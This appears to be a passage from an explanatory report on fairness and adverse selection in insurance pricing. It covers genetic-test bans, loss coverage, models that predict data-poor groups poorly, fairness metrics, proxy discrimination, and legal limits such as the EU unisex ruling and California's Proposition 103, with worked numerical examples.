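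Real policies cover many diseases at once. For a policy bundling all the diseases that apply to each sex, the study gives the lowest implicit tax that anyone up to the 80th percentile of risk would face:

| What customers know | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk factors only | 9% | 9% |
| Today's polygenic scores as well | 31% | 27% |
| Future scores, lower bound | 54% | 46% |
| Future scores, upper bound | 244% | 146% |

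Hendren's figures for the same measure were 7% to 35% in markets that work and 43% to 83% where insurers refuse applicants. The market would therefore probably survive if every customer knew today's scores. If they knew either version of the future scores, the measure would fall in the range where insurers refuse applicants.

The researchers then built a simple market model for insurance against heart conditions, using data from the Health and Retirement Study. When customers know only ordinary risk factors, about 30% of them buy cover. When they also know today's genetic scores, 21.4% do. With future scores, even at the lower bound, the market collapses and nobody buys.

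The result depends on how many people take a test. If only 10% know their scores, there is little selection, however good the scores become. At 50%, the bundled policies fall just below Hendren's refusal range with the lower-bound scores and inside it with the upper-bound scores. A separate simulation, *A simulation study for multifactorial genetic disorders*, found that the accuracy of the scores affected premiums most, but that the share of people who know their scores also had a substantial effect.

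Others expect a smaller effect. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* argues that almost everyone will have high scores for some diseases and low scores for others, so the high and low risks should partly cancel out. The results for bundled policies partly support this. With today's scores, the implicit tax for men is 31% on a bundled policy, compared with 60% on cover for prostate cancer alone. But bundling does not offset enough risk to keep the market out of the danger range once scores improve. The argument is stronger for life insurance, because existing scores predict length of life poorly and twin studies attribute only about a quarter of its variation to genes.

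Azevedo and colleagues do not say when scores will reach the accuracy they assume, and even their lower bound is far above today's level for several diseases. In their model, customers combine genetic and ordinary risks correctly and act on the result, which Huntington's families often do not. The model also holds the insurer's other information fixed, but the customer's advantage will shrink if insurers learn to predict disease better from blood tests or medical records.

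In the same study, if insurers charged all men the same price for the bundled policy, ignoring even smoking and family history, the implicit tax would be 69% without any genetic data. Genetic bans have cost little so far partly because they still allow the rest of medical underwriting.

### Can some adverse selection be a good thing?

Guy Thomas, a British actuary, argues in the 2017 book *Loss Coverage* that protection can improve even when a ban raises prices. He measures protection by loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for. This measure gives more weight to cover for high-risk people, because they are more likely to need it.

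Suppose 10,000 people could buy $100,000 of life cover for a fixed term. Of these, 9,000 have a 1% chance of dying during the term and 1,000 have a 4% chance, so the expected number of deaths is 130. When each group pays a fair price for its own risk, 40% of each group buys cover. A ban then forces insurers to charge both groups the same price. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price rise reduces the number of buyers by about 0.5%.

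| | Separate prices | One price, elasticity 0.5 | One price, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for lower-risk people | $1,000 | $1,545 | $2,412 |
| Price for higher-risk people | $4,000 | $1,545 | $2,412 |
| Lower-risk buyers | 3,600 | 2,896 | 961 |
| Higher-risk buyers | 400 | 644 | 854 |
| Expected deaths covered | 52.0 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| Share of expected deaths covered | 40% | 42% | 34% |

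With the lower elasticity, 460 fewer people have insurance and the price is above the $1,300 it would be if everyone bought insurance. These are the usual signs of adverse selection, yet insurance covers more of the deaths. With the higher elasticity, so many lower-risk people leave that insurance covers fewer of the deaths.

When both groups react to price in the same way, the dividing line is an elasticity of 1. If n people in a group buy at its own fair price, and the group has risk μ and elasticity λ, then n(π/μ)^−λ of them buy at a single price π.

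1. The insurer breaks even when π = A/B, where A is the sum of nμ^(1+λ) over the groups and B is the sum of nμ^λ.
2. The losses covered are then A × π^−λ, which equals A^(1−λ) × B^λ.
3. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, this is at least the sum of nμ when λ is between 0 and 1. That sum is the amount covered at separate prices. When λ is above 1, the inequality reverses.

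Published estimates of the elasticity of demand for life insurance are mostly below 1, which supports Thomas's argument. The common objection that pooling weakens the incentive to reduce risk also has little force here, since people can't change their genes to earn a discount, as a homeowner can by replacing a roof.

A stronger objection is that loss coverage ignores what happens to lower-risk people. In the middle column of the table, 704 of them give up their insurance and those who keep it pay $545 more, while only 244 higher-risk people gain cover. Economists who judge a market by how much customers value their cover would count those losses, and might reject a change even if it raises loss coverage.

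Loss coverage also rises when high-risk people buy more insurance than their families need. Before Australia's ban passed, the country's financial advisers' association warned in Riskinfo's *FAAA Raises Concerns Over Genetic Test Bill* (2026) that a customer already paying extra because of a known result "could seek to double or quadruple their level of insurance", at the expense of other customers. The ban applies to any amount of cover, whereas the UK code makes an exception for Huntington's disease above a set limit.

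The elasticities are also uncertain for customers who know their genetic risk, because researchers estimated them mostly from customers who didn't. A man who learns that his chance of prostate cancer is 0.4% would probably drop a policy priced for a 5.2% chance much more readily than those estimates imply. If the market for critical illness insurance collapsed, as it does in the model with future scores, loss coverage would be zero. Thomas's argument therefore fits rare mutations, which change the price little, better than widely used polygenic scores.

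### A family history and no test

When insurers may not use unfavourable genetic test results, some people still pay more because they haven't been tested. Australian insurers may charge extra for a family history of disease, and customers may volunteer a favourable result to remove the extra charge. Untested people with the same family history can't do this.

Suppose 100 people each have a parent with a high-risk mutation, and so a 50% chance of carrying it. Carriers have an expected loss of $900 a year and non-carriers $300. If nobody takes a test, a fair price for the group is $600. People who test negative show the insurer their result and pay $300. The insurer can't ask anyone else whether they have taken a test, so it has to charge untested people the same as people who know they are carriers.

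| People tested | Cleared, now paying $300 | Price for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $600 |
| 10 | 5 | $616 |
| 60 | 30 | $729 |
| 100 | 50 | $900 |

An untested person's expected loss is $600 in every row, but the price rises as more relatives of patients take the test. It would rise further if known carriers bought more cover than others. This is the same unravelling as in the telematics example, and here it affects people who already pay extra. The effect is small at the testing rates seen in Huntington's families.

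*Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* points out that if a good result lowers the premium, people may feel pressured to take a genetic test they don't want, which undermines what lawyers call the right not to know. That right matters particularly for Huntington's disease, which has no cure.

Australian law partly limits this pressure. Insurers may not offer people incentives to supply genetic information, so they probably can't advertise a discount for good results. But a customer who pays extra because of a family history has a reason to test anyway. The Actuaries Institute's *Life Insurance* recommended that people who volunteer any result should have to submit all of them, so that they can't share only the good ones. That would make the volunteered evidence more reliable, but it wouldn't help people who haven't been tested.

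A regulator could also forbid insurers to use good results. The price in the example would then stay at $600 for all 100 people, as long as those who tested clear kept buying. Some of them would leave, since they would be paying twice their expected loss. The regulator could also stop insurers from using family history. That would spread the cost over all customers, but it would remove the safeguard that the Australian Treasury relied on when it estimated that the ban would cost little.

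Polygenic scores could extend the problem to people without a family history, because people could volunteer a good score, though some are less able to do so than others. Azevedo and colleagues left out participants without European ancestry because well-tested scores for them were not yet readily available. Submissions to the Australian Treasury said that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are underrepresented in genetic databases, and that many don't feel safe taking part in testing because of past exploitative research.

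## When the model predicts some groups badly

Polygenic scores may predict risk less accurately for people without European ancestry, and ordinary pricing models can have the same weakness. A model may predict claims well for most customers but badly for a group whose members are rare in the data or have short records.

Such a group doesn't necessarily pay a higher average price. Let μ be a customer's true expected loss and π the price the model sets, leaving loadings aside. Three quantities can then differ between groups:

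- The average price is E(π | group).
- The average error is E(π − μ | group). It is above zero if the group as a whole pays too much.
- The typical size of the error is the square root of E((π − μ)² | group). It is large if the model can't tell the group's members apart.

Young drivers have more accidents, so their average price may be high even when the average error in their prices is zero. A group can also pay exactly the right total while nearly every member pays the wrong price.

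### Two groups with the same average risk

Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In each group, 50 people have a 2% chance of a $10,000 claim and 50 have a 10% chance, so the average expected loss is $600. The insurer has good data on group A, and its model predicts every member's risk correctly. It has no useful data on group B, so the model gives everyone in it the average risk of 6%. The insurer refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a set limit.

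| | A, 2% risk | A, 10% risk | B, 2% risk | B, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 2% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Refusal above 5% | Pays $200 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Refusal above 7% | Pays $200 | Refused | Pays $600 | Pays $600 |

Because its data on group B is poor, the insurer refuses everyone in that group when the limit is 5%, including 50 people it would accept if they belonged to group A. When the limit is 7%, it accepts everyone in group B, including 50 people it would refuse if they belonged to group A.

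The low-risk members of group B get no cover at the first limit and pay three times their expected loss at the second. The missing data never harms the high-risk members, who pay $600 at the second limit for cover with an expected loss of $1,000. The insurer breaks even on group B as long as everyone stays. If half of the low-risk members leave, the average expected loss of the rest rises to $733.

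### How a fairness test can miss the problem

Researchers have several ways to judge whether a model treats groups fairly. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, define the two most common, demographic parity and equalized odds. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, prefer two others for insurance. Applied to the prices in the example, before any refusals, the four measures disagree:

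| Measure | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same spread of prices in both groups | Fails, although both average $600 |
| Equalized odds | The same spread of prices among people with the same actual claims | Fails |
| Sufficiency (weak form) | The same average claims among people who pay the same price | Passes |
| Multicalibration | Sufficiency, with average claims equal to the price | Passes |

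Multicalibration means that E(Y | π = p, S = s) = p for every price p and group s, where Y is a customer's claims, π is the price and S is the group. Denuit and colleagues favour it because it prevents any group from subsidising another at any price level. An insurer can also use it to show that people who pay the same premium get the same return on average, whatever their group. Group B passes because the test detects errors in averages, and the model's lack of information about the group causes none, since the $400 overcharge on each low-risk member cancels the $400 undercharge on each high-risk one.

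Demographic parity has a different drawback. Grari and colleagues point out that it would charge young and old drivers the same on average, so older drivers would pay for the accidents of the young. It also conflicts with sufficiency whenever groups have different average claims:

1. Under sufficiency, average claims depend only on the price, so E(Y | π, S) = g(π) for some function g.
2. Averaging over each group gives E(Y | S) = E(g(π) | S).
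3. Under parity, prices have the same spread in every group, so the right-hand side is the same for all of them. Their average claims must then be equal.

An insurer whose customer groups differ in average claims has to choose between predicting claims accurately and charging the groups similar average premiums. In tests on motor insurance data, *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) found that the model with every available feature had the lowest prediction error and the largest gap in average premiums between men and women.

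Lenders and machine-learning researchers often use another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks people by risk. The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen person who had a claim a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting a tie as half. In group B it is 0.5, no better than chance. In group A it is only about 0.68, even though the model's risk estimates are exact, because most people with a 10% risk have no claim. A low AUC can therefore come from missing data or from luck, and a good study has to separate the two.

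### Thin files in mortgage lending

The closest large tests come from lending, where researchers can see loan applications and later defaults. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to property and marketing data. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2016. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

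The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and income from a credit bureau's estimate.

They then tested whether better modelling would close the gap. They trained a standard statistical model and two machine-learning models on data from 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables. They also tried giving each group its own model and, separately, reweighting the data so that minority and low-income applicants counted as much as everyone else. Neither step made much difference, and the machine-learning models had similar gaps to the standard one.

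The credit files themselves explained much more of the gap. Among people with one or two accounts, the score's AUC was 0.72, against 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of varied loans together accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often miss, didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these applicants' incomes may be less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict from any file.

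To estimate how the noise affected lending, they built a model of a lender that combines the credit score with other information. They estimated it partly with data from the periods just before regulators examined banks' lending in poorer areas. Banks relaxed their standards in those periods, which showed how risky the borrowers near the approval cutoff were. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants, compared with over 50% of others. In the model, making the score as precise for minority applicants as for others raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer mistaken refusals.

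For low-income applicants, the same change added only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score also identified people whom lenders had approved by mistake. The estimates for these applicants are less certain because lending to them responded more weakly to the examinations.

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare standard default models with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest predicted default better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from lenders switching to it. In a simple model of a competitive market, its predictions made interest rates differ more both between and within groups. The paper attributes this mainly to the method's flexibility in fitting complicated patterns, and much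 less to its ability to work out a borrower's race from other variables.

Both studies use loans that are now about a decade old, and neither tests pretrained models. Blattner and Nelson's result still suggests a limit to what such models can do, because even a better model can extract little more from a credit file with one entry.

### What carries over from loans to insurance

Blattner and Nelson list insurance among the markets that use credit scores, so lenders and insurers often assess the same people with thin credit files. But missing a loan payment is different from crashing a car, and their study did not test whether the scores predict claims less well for minority customers. Car insurers also know the vehicle, the address and the driver's age. In the mortgage model, removing everything except the credit score widened the gap in mistaken refusals, so other information probably softens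 the effect of a thin file in insurance too.

The effect on who gets accepted could go the other way. Assume that true risks in a group follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that the model explains a share R of their variance. If its predictions are right on average, they follow a narrower bell curve around the same mean. The share of the group with predicted risk below a limit t is

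Φ((t − m)/(σ√R)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger R moves this share towards one half. If a better model doubled R, a lender that approved 35% of a group would approve about 39%. The US health insurers in Hendren's study accepted six out of seven applicants, or 86%. Under the same assumptions they would accept about 77%.

Insurance risks don't follow a bell curve and insurers often refuse people for specific conditions, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Where insurers accept most applicants, poor data about a group probably leads them to accept more of its members. The group's low-risk members are then harmed through the price, which Blattner and Nelson left out of their model.

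A refused borrower also can't build the record that would help with the next application, so their credit file can stay thin. Refusal could have the same effect in insurance, although most drivers avoid it because they have to buy cover from some insurer.

### What insurers' own data show

The best direct evidence concerns average prices. The FCA staff research note *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, uses 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. The researchers didn't know policyholders' ethnicity, so they used census figures for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They compared premiums after adjusting for the insurer's own estimate of expected claims, the customer's age, policy type and whether the area was rural or urban.

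In Luton, where 43% of residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds, the unadjusted difference in premiums was almost £300. The adjustments reduced it to £28 on a premium of £627, or about 4.5%, and Luton had one of the largest remaining differences. An earlier analysis by the charity Citizens Advice found a gap of £307 among people seeking debt advice, but it had no data on claims.

These results are good evidence against a large surcharge for living in a minority area, provided that insurers' estimates of claims are right. If an insurer overestimated claims in Luton, the adjustment would treat the mistake as real risk. Actual claims costs also generally rose with an area's minority share, which makes a large mistake less likely, though far more of the claims records were missing. The analysis also doesn't measure errors that cancel out within an area, as they do in group B. Barakov and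 colleagues suggest that part of the remaining £28 could be a charge for uncertainty, but they couldn't check this without the insurers' pricing formulas.

In American home insurance, the reported gaps are larger but less adjusted for risk. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) compared 216,151 quotes for the same hypothetical homeowner and a $350,000 house across nearly 33,000 zip codes (described in RISMedia, 2026). Over a 30-year mortgage, owners in Black communities would pay about $15,000 more than owners in white communities, and owners in Hispanic communities at least $28,500 more. Identical houses face different storms, fires and repair costs in different places, so a gap in quotes alone doesn't show that a model predicts badly.

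Price corrections can help some groups more than others. In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), race was the third most important predictor in the fitted model, after age and years of education. An alternative pricing method clearly narrowed the gap between Black and white customers but hardly changed the gap between white customers and a mixed "Other" group. Such a catch-all category may contain people with little in common, which would make it a poor basis for a correction.

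Evidence on other data-poor customers is thinner still:

- **Migrants and newcomers:** There appears to be no published test of whether insurers' models predict worse for people without a local driving or credit record. The consumer group Fairer Finance reports that UK car and home insurers use up to 400 data points, including place of birth, but that doesn't show how accurate their predictions are.
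- **People on low incomes:** The lending results suggest that models may rank them less accurately, but there seems to be no equivalent test on insurance claims.
- **Small firms:** Apart from the study of employers' health plans by Kshirsagar and colleagues, there seems to be no comparable test for business insurance.
- **Unusual homes and vehicles:** Blier-Wong's concern about image models and rare building types is a reasoned one, but it would take a measured error rate by type of building to confirm it.

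Lending is easier to study than insurance, partly because the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes lenders report their mortgages, including borrowers' income and race. The Consumer Federation of America wants insurers to similarly publish transaction-level data every year.

### Classes too small to price

Dividing policyholders into finer classes can create errors, even when the insurer measures everyone equally well. Suppose every policyholder has a 5% chance of a claim each year and the insurer prices each class on its own record. The observed claim rate for a class of n policies will have a standard deviation of about √(0.05 × 0.95/n) through luck alone.

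| Policies in the class | Typical chance error in the rate | As a share of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 44% |
| 25 | 4.4 points | 87% |

With 25 policies per class, some customers would pay nothing toward claims and others would pay several times the fair price, even though they all have the same risk.

Splitting a class can make prices worse even when the difference between its halves is real. Let a class of n policies consist of two equal halves whose true claim rates are d above and d below the average. One price for the whole class has an expected squared error of d² + s²/n, where s² is the variance of one policy's yearly claims. Separate prices remove d², but each rests on half as many policies, so the error becomes 2s²/n. The split helps only if

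n > s²/d².

With true rates of 4% and 6%, d is 0.01 and s² is about 0.0475, so the class needs at least 475 policies. In a class of 200, the insurer would predict better by ignoring the real difference in rates.

Small groups reach this point first. A rare type of house may have too few claims to support even its own class, let alone the many subclasses that a common type can support. Flexible models face the same trade-off even though they don't draw explicit classes, because with few claims they can fit accidental patterns (overfitting). Blier-Wong notes that adapting a large pretrained model to a small portfolio can also erase useful general patterns the model had learned.

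Credibility weighting reduces the damage, as it did for the small life insurance sectors, but low-risk members of a small class still pay close to the average.

### Remedies and who pays for them

The most direct remedy is to collect more data about the group, and Blattner and Nelson's results suggest this would help more than a better algorithm. Who gains depends on the insurer's refusal limit. If it refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, good data on group B would let 50 low-risk people buy cover for $200 each and leave the other 50 no worse off. If the limit is 7%, the same data would save the low-risk members $400 each, but the insurer would then refuse the other 50. The data also has to be cheap, and people have to be willing to share it. Many drivers refuse telematics.

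Insurers can also check a model's accuracy separately for each group, since a good overall score can hide local errors. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) shows this with synthetic data from a study of a widely used health-care algorithm. The algorithm favoured white patients because it used health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The 2026 audit sorted patients into "pockets" whose features predict illness in similar ways. It detected no overall error, but the score underpredicted illness in a pocket holding a third of the patient-years and overpredicted it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and a racial gap remained within it.

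Insurers try to predict costs, so the mistake in the health-care algorithm wouldn't bias their prices in the same way. Looking for local errors would still work on claims, but it takes many of them. The ratio of actual to expected claims in a group varies by roughly 1/√c through luck, where c is the expected number of claims. Detecting a 20% error with reasonable confidence takes about 100 claims, or 2,000 policy-years at a 5% claim rate. The groups with the least data are therefore the hardest to check.

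Checking for gaps by ethnicity also requires information that insurers often don't have. Major UK car insurers told the FCA that they don't collect it. Regulators surveyed for an article in Actuarial Review generally wanted insurers to use several bias tests, but some doubted the accuracy of inferring race from names and addresses. If the inference fails more often in some neighbourhoods than in others, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

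When a check shows an error in a group's average price, Denuit and colleagues propose correcting it group by group, with credibility adjustments where data are scarce. If a model predicts 20 claims from a group at one price level and the group makes 30, a full correction would raise the price by 50%, while a correction with a credibility weight of 0.2 would raise it by 10%. With the smaller correction, a real error takes longer to disappear. The method can't help the low-risk members of group B, because the group's average price was already right.

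An insurer can also account for a prediction's uncertainty. It might refuse applicants only when it is confident that their risk exceeds the limit, and otherwise ask for an inspection or offer the average price. With a limit of 5%, group B would then get cover at $600 instead of none. The insurer risks having mostly high-risk members accept. If it adds a loading for that risk, the low-risk members of group B pay still more because the group lacks data. If it spreads the cost over all its customers, a rival that doesn't insure group B can undercut it.

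Changing a model to make prices fairer also costs money. In modelling by Huang of UNSW Sydney, a loss of less than 1% in prediction accuracy could cut an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*. Some customers gained and others lost, even when the average change was small. Huang also found that correcting the prediction model alone didn't guarantee fair final prices, because insurers adjust prices after the model makes its prediction. Baumann identifies cases in other automated decisions where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

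## What legal limits on risk classification do

An insurer that gives up some accuracy to treat a group more fairly can lose the customers who are cheaper to insure to a rival that doesn't. A law avoids this by binding every insurer in the market. Some laws forbid insurers to use a particular fact about a customer. Others limit how much the fact may count, or tell insurers what to assume when it is missing. Newer laws make insurers test or document their models. Older arrangements let insurers keep using their data but ensure that people can get cover.

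Most of these laws protect people with a trait the insurer knows or could easily find out, such as sex or a past illness, and few deal with missing information.

### Banning a factor: sex in European insurance

An EU directive of 2004 required insurers to treat men and women equally, but let member states exempt products for which sex was an accurate guide to risk. According to the Society of Actuaries (2012), all 27 states exempted life insurance and annuities, while nine required equal prices for men and women in some other line, most often car insurance. After the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, the European Court of Justice ruled on March 1, 2011 that using sex as a risk factor should not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals, according to HM Treasury's summary. Insurers had until December 21, 2012 to comply. Barry and Charpentier trace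 the reasoning to the idea that people have no influence over their sex, just as they have none over their race.

*Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (Canadian Underwriter, 2013) reports changes in young UK drivers' premiums that the comparison site MoneySupermarket measured less than a month after the deadline. The "before" and "after" columns below are derived from those changes.

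| Drivers aged 17–19 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | about £1,045 | about £1,276 | +£231 (22.1%) |
| Men | about £1,643 | about £1,459 | −£184 (11.2%) |

The gap between men's and women's premiums fell from about £600 to about £180. Uswitch (2013), another comparison site, reported a 50% rise for women who had just passed their test, so the size of the change depends on which site's customers are counted. On average, the ban raised young women's premiums by more than it lowered young men's.

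The ban on pricing by sex mattered most for people with short records. Insurers can price a 45-year-old driver on decades of claims history, but new drivers have almost none, and sex had been one of the few useful things insurers knew about them.

Montana banned sex-based insurance prices for decades before repealing the law in 2021. The Consumer Federation of America's *Montana Auto Insurers Often Charge Women More Since State Repealed Ban* (2022) tested four large car insurers, which evidently disagreed about how sex should affect the price. Two charged women more, one charged men more and one charged both the same, with differences of up to $230 a year.

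### How a model rebuilds a banned factor

A proxy variable is a permitted fact that carries information about a banned one. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral-looking factor is useful partly because it correlates with a protected trait. They argue that a machine-learning model with enough data will find such factors, even if no one intends it to, whenever the banned trait helps predict claims and the model can't get the same information more directly.

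Suppose 100 young men each have an expected loss of $800, and 100 young women $400. Eighty of the men and 20 of the women drive powerful cars, but the type of car has no effect on claims. If the law bans sex as a factor, the insurer's model estimates an average loss of $720 for drivers of powerful cars and $480 for other drivers, and the insurer charges those amounts. Men then pay $672 on average and women $528. The ban reduces the gap from $400 to $144, so 36% of it remains.

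There is a general rule behind the 36%. Let M be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let X be the permitted factors, and let men cost d more than women whatever their X. If nothing else affects claims, the average price gap that remains is

d × Var(E[M | X]) / Var(M).

The fraction is the share of the variation in sex that the permitted factors explain. In this example, a car's power explains 36%. If an insurer added occupation, shopping habits and phone data, and all the factors together explained 90%, the gap would return to $360. Each new source of data therefore weakens the ban a little, even if no single source explains much.

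The ban also changes who pays more. A woman with a powerful car pays $720, compared with $400 when insurers could use her sex and $600 if everyone paid the same. She pays more because she resembles men in her choice of car, which is irrelevant to her risk.

The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed a way to stop this. The insurer includes sex when it fits the model, to measure how well the car itself predicts claims. This means it has to collect data on sex even though it may not base prices on it. When it calculates prices, it sets the sex variable to its average for everyone. In the example, the car has no predictive value of its own, so everybody pays $600.

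Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared this method with simply deleting sex from the formula. They used 2011 data on about 37,000 liability policies from a German car insurer. The data predate the ban, so their results are forecasts. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women, while women paid €8 more between 41 and 45 and €37 more between 71 and 75. The two methods gave almost the same prices for drivers in the middle age groups but different prices for the young and the old, with the largest difference for young women. At 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, so engine power could partly stand in for sex in the formula.

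Deleting sex reduced the model's fit by less than 1%, which Aseervatham and colleagues read as a sign that other factors had replaced it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about 4% of the drivers were under 26, and removing a factor that matters mainly for them would hardly change the overall fit even if nothing replaced it. In a separate simulation where the banned factor had a correlation of 0.6 with a permitted one, about 30% of the original gap remained. That is close to the 36% in the example, which has the same correlation.

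The European Commission's guidelines, as Aseervatham and colleagues quote them, let insurers use factors correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that charging builders more could still be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men, and that using something like shoe size as a direct stand-in for sex would be unlawful. A car's power is a harder case because it is probably both a risk factor and a stand-in for sex.

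Prices since the ban don't show how much of the remaining gap between men's and women's quotes comes from proxies. The BBC's *Motor insurance cost 'widens between sexes'* (2017) reports that average quotes for men were 20% above those for women in January 2013 and 27% above in mid-2017. Insurers put the gap down to differences in cars, mileage and claims records. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, 30-year-olds using "Mr" got average quotes of £1,127 in early 2025, against £814 to £953 for the three female titles. Neither comparison holds car, mileage or job constant, so both gaps could reflect real differences in risk.

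### Ranking factors: California's Proposition 103

Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure that also gave California control over home insurance rates, takes a milder approach to car insurance. It lets insurers use many factors but ranks them. A driver's safety record must affect the premium most, then annual mileage, then years of driving experience. Any other factor the state allows, such as where the car is kept, must count for less than these.

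To enforce a ranking of rating factors, a regulator has to define how to measure each factor's weight. *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (California Court of Appeal, 2000) describes the method. The insurer calculates each customer's premium with and without the factor, then averages the absolute differences across customers. If a safety record raises one customer's premium by $75 and lowers two others' by $50 and $25, its weight is $50.

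If the weights come out in the wrong order, the insurer must "pump" some factors and "temper" others. Suppose the base price is $800, and high-mileage drivers pay 1.5 times that ($1,200) while low-mileage drivers pay half ($400). Tempering the multipliers to 1.2 and 0.8 changes these prices to $960 and $640. The total is still $1,600, but low-mileage drivers now pay for some of the high-mileage drivers' claims. Tempering location similarly shifts costs from cities to rural areas. In that case there was disputed evidence that a stricter reading of the law would lower premiums in seven counties and raise them in the other 51.

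The 1996 regulations compared the weight of each of the three main factors with the average weight of all the optional ones, so an insurer could lower that average by adding trivial optional factors. State Farm's weights for liability cover were 20.65 for safety record, 13.64 for mileage and 10.51 for experience. Its territory factor had a weight of 34.6, and sex and marital status together had 25.1, but its ten optional factors, several of them trivial, averaged 9.82. With only the four largest optional factors, the average would have been about 22.4, and the plan would have failed the test. The court still upheld the regulations.

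In 2006 the state closed the loophole by barring insurers from giving any optional factor more weight than any of the three main ones, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Prop 103's Good Driver Reforms Clear Last Hurdle* (2006). Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the Automobile Club of Southern California planned to cut about $133 million from the annual bills of nearly a million customers. Rival insurers opposed the rules and threatened to sue. One company's announcement doesn't show what happened to prices across the state. By itself, ranking the factors only redistributes premiums, so part of that cut must have come from the club's margins or from other decisions.

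Simulations for California give a better idea of the usual effect. In a 1995 paper listed in the California Department of Insurance's *Auto Studies*, ranking the factors properly raised six-month bodily injury premiums by $100 or more for about 4% of customers and cut them by as much for another 4%. Most customers stayed within $30 of their old price. An earlier study listed there replaced age, marital status and sex with years licensed, a proxy chosen openly to keep prices steady. About 74% of customers stayed within 5% of their old premium, while young married drivers paid 11% more on average and young single drivers 3% to 9% less.

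California's ranking of pricing factors does little for new drivers. Years of driving experience is one of the three factors that must count most, so the law requires insurers to give weight to something new drivers lack. The ranking is also part of the reason California car insurers can't price on telematics, which might have given new drivers a record sooner.

### When the record itself is missing

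Rules about missing information are rarer. The clearest American example concerns credit-based insurance scores, which most states let car and home insurers use. Millions of adults have no credit file, or one too thin to score. In 2002 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, wrote a model law that many states have since adopted in some form. It tells an insurer that can't obtain a score to do one of three things:

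- treat the customer as having neutral credit, with "neutral" defined by the insurer;
- leave credit out and use only its other factors;
- do something else that the regulator approves, after showing that the absence of a score is related to risk.

Suppose drivers with middling scores have an expected loss of $800, while drivers without a score average $900 and make up 5% of customers. If the insurer charges unscored drivers the neutral price of $800, it loses an average of $100 on each, and spreading that loss over everyone else adds about $5 to their premiums. If unscored drivers averaged $700 instead, the neutral price would overcharge them by $100. The rule prevents a large surcharge for having no file, but it does not ensure that the price matches expected losses. The rule's third option also lets an insurer with good enough statistics charge unscored drivers more as a group, including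 careful newcomers.

The rule helps only people who have no score, not those whose score is unreliable because it is based on one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson found the worst predictions in files of that kind. There seems to be no published study of how the rule has affected premiums. According to Consumer Watchdog, California bars car insurers from using credit scores or prior insurance as rating factors. A complete ban is a blunter way to solve the missing-record problem, because customers without a credit history lose nothing if insurers can't use anyone's.

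Proposition 103 contains a similar rule. Under the text published by FindLaw, the absence of earlier car insurance may not by itself affect a driver's price, insurability or eligibility for California's Good Driver Discount, which must be at least 20%. This protects people who have never owned a car, have been abroad or have let a policy lapse. Insurers must sell the discounted policy to any driver who qualifies, but qualifying requires three years with a licence, by which time the driver is no longer data-poor.

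Places can lack data too. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that a California insurer may rely on its own claims for a zip code only if they cover at least 6,000 accidents. Otherwise it must blend in the state's figures, and if there is still too little data, it may group the zip code with others. The insurers with the widest price gaps between minority and other areas said in their filings that they grouped zip codes this way. Grouping can give a risky area with few policies the average of its less risky neighbours, so that its drivers pay too little while those in a city area with similar risk and ample data pay more.

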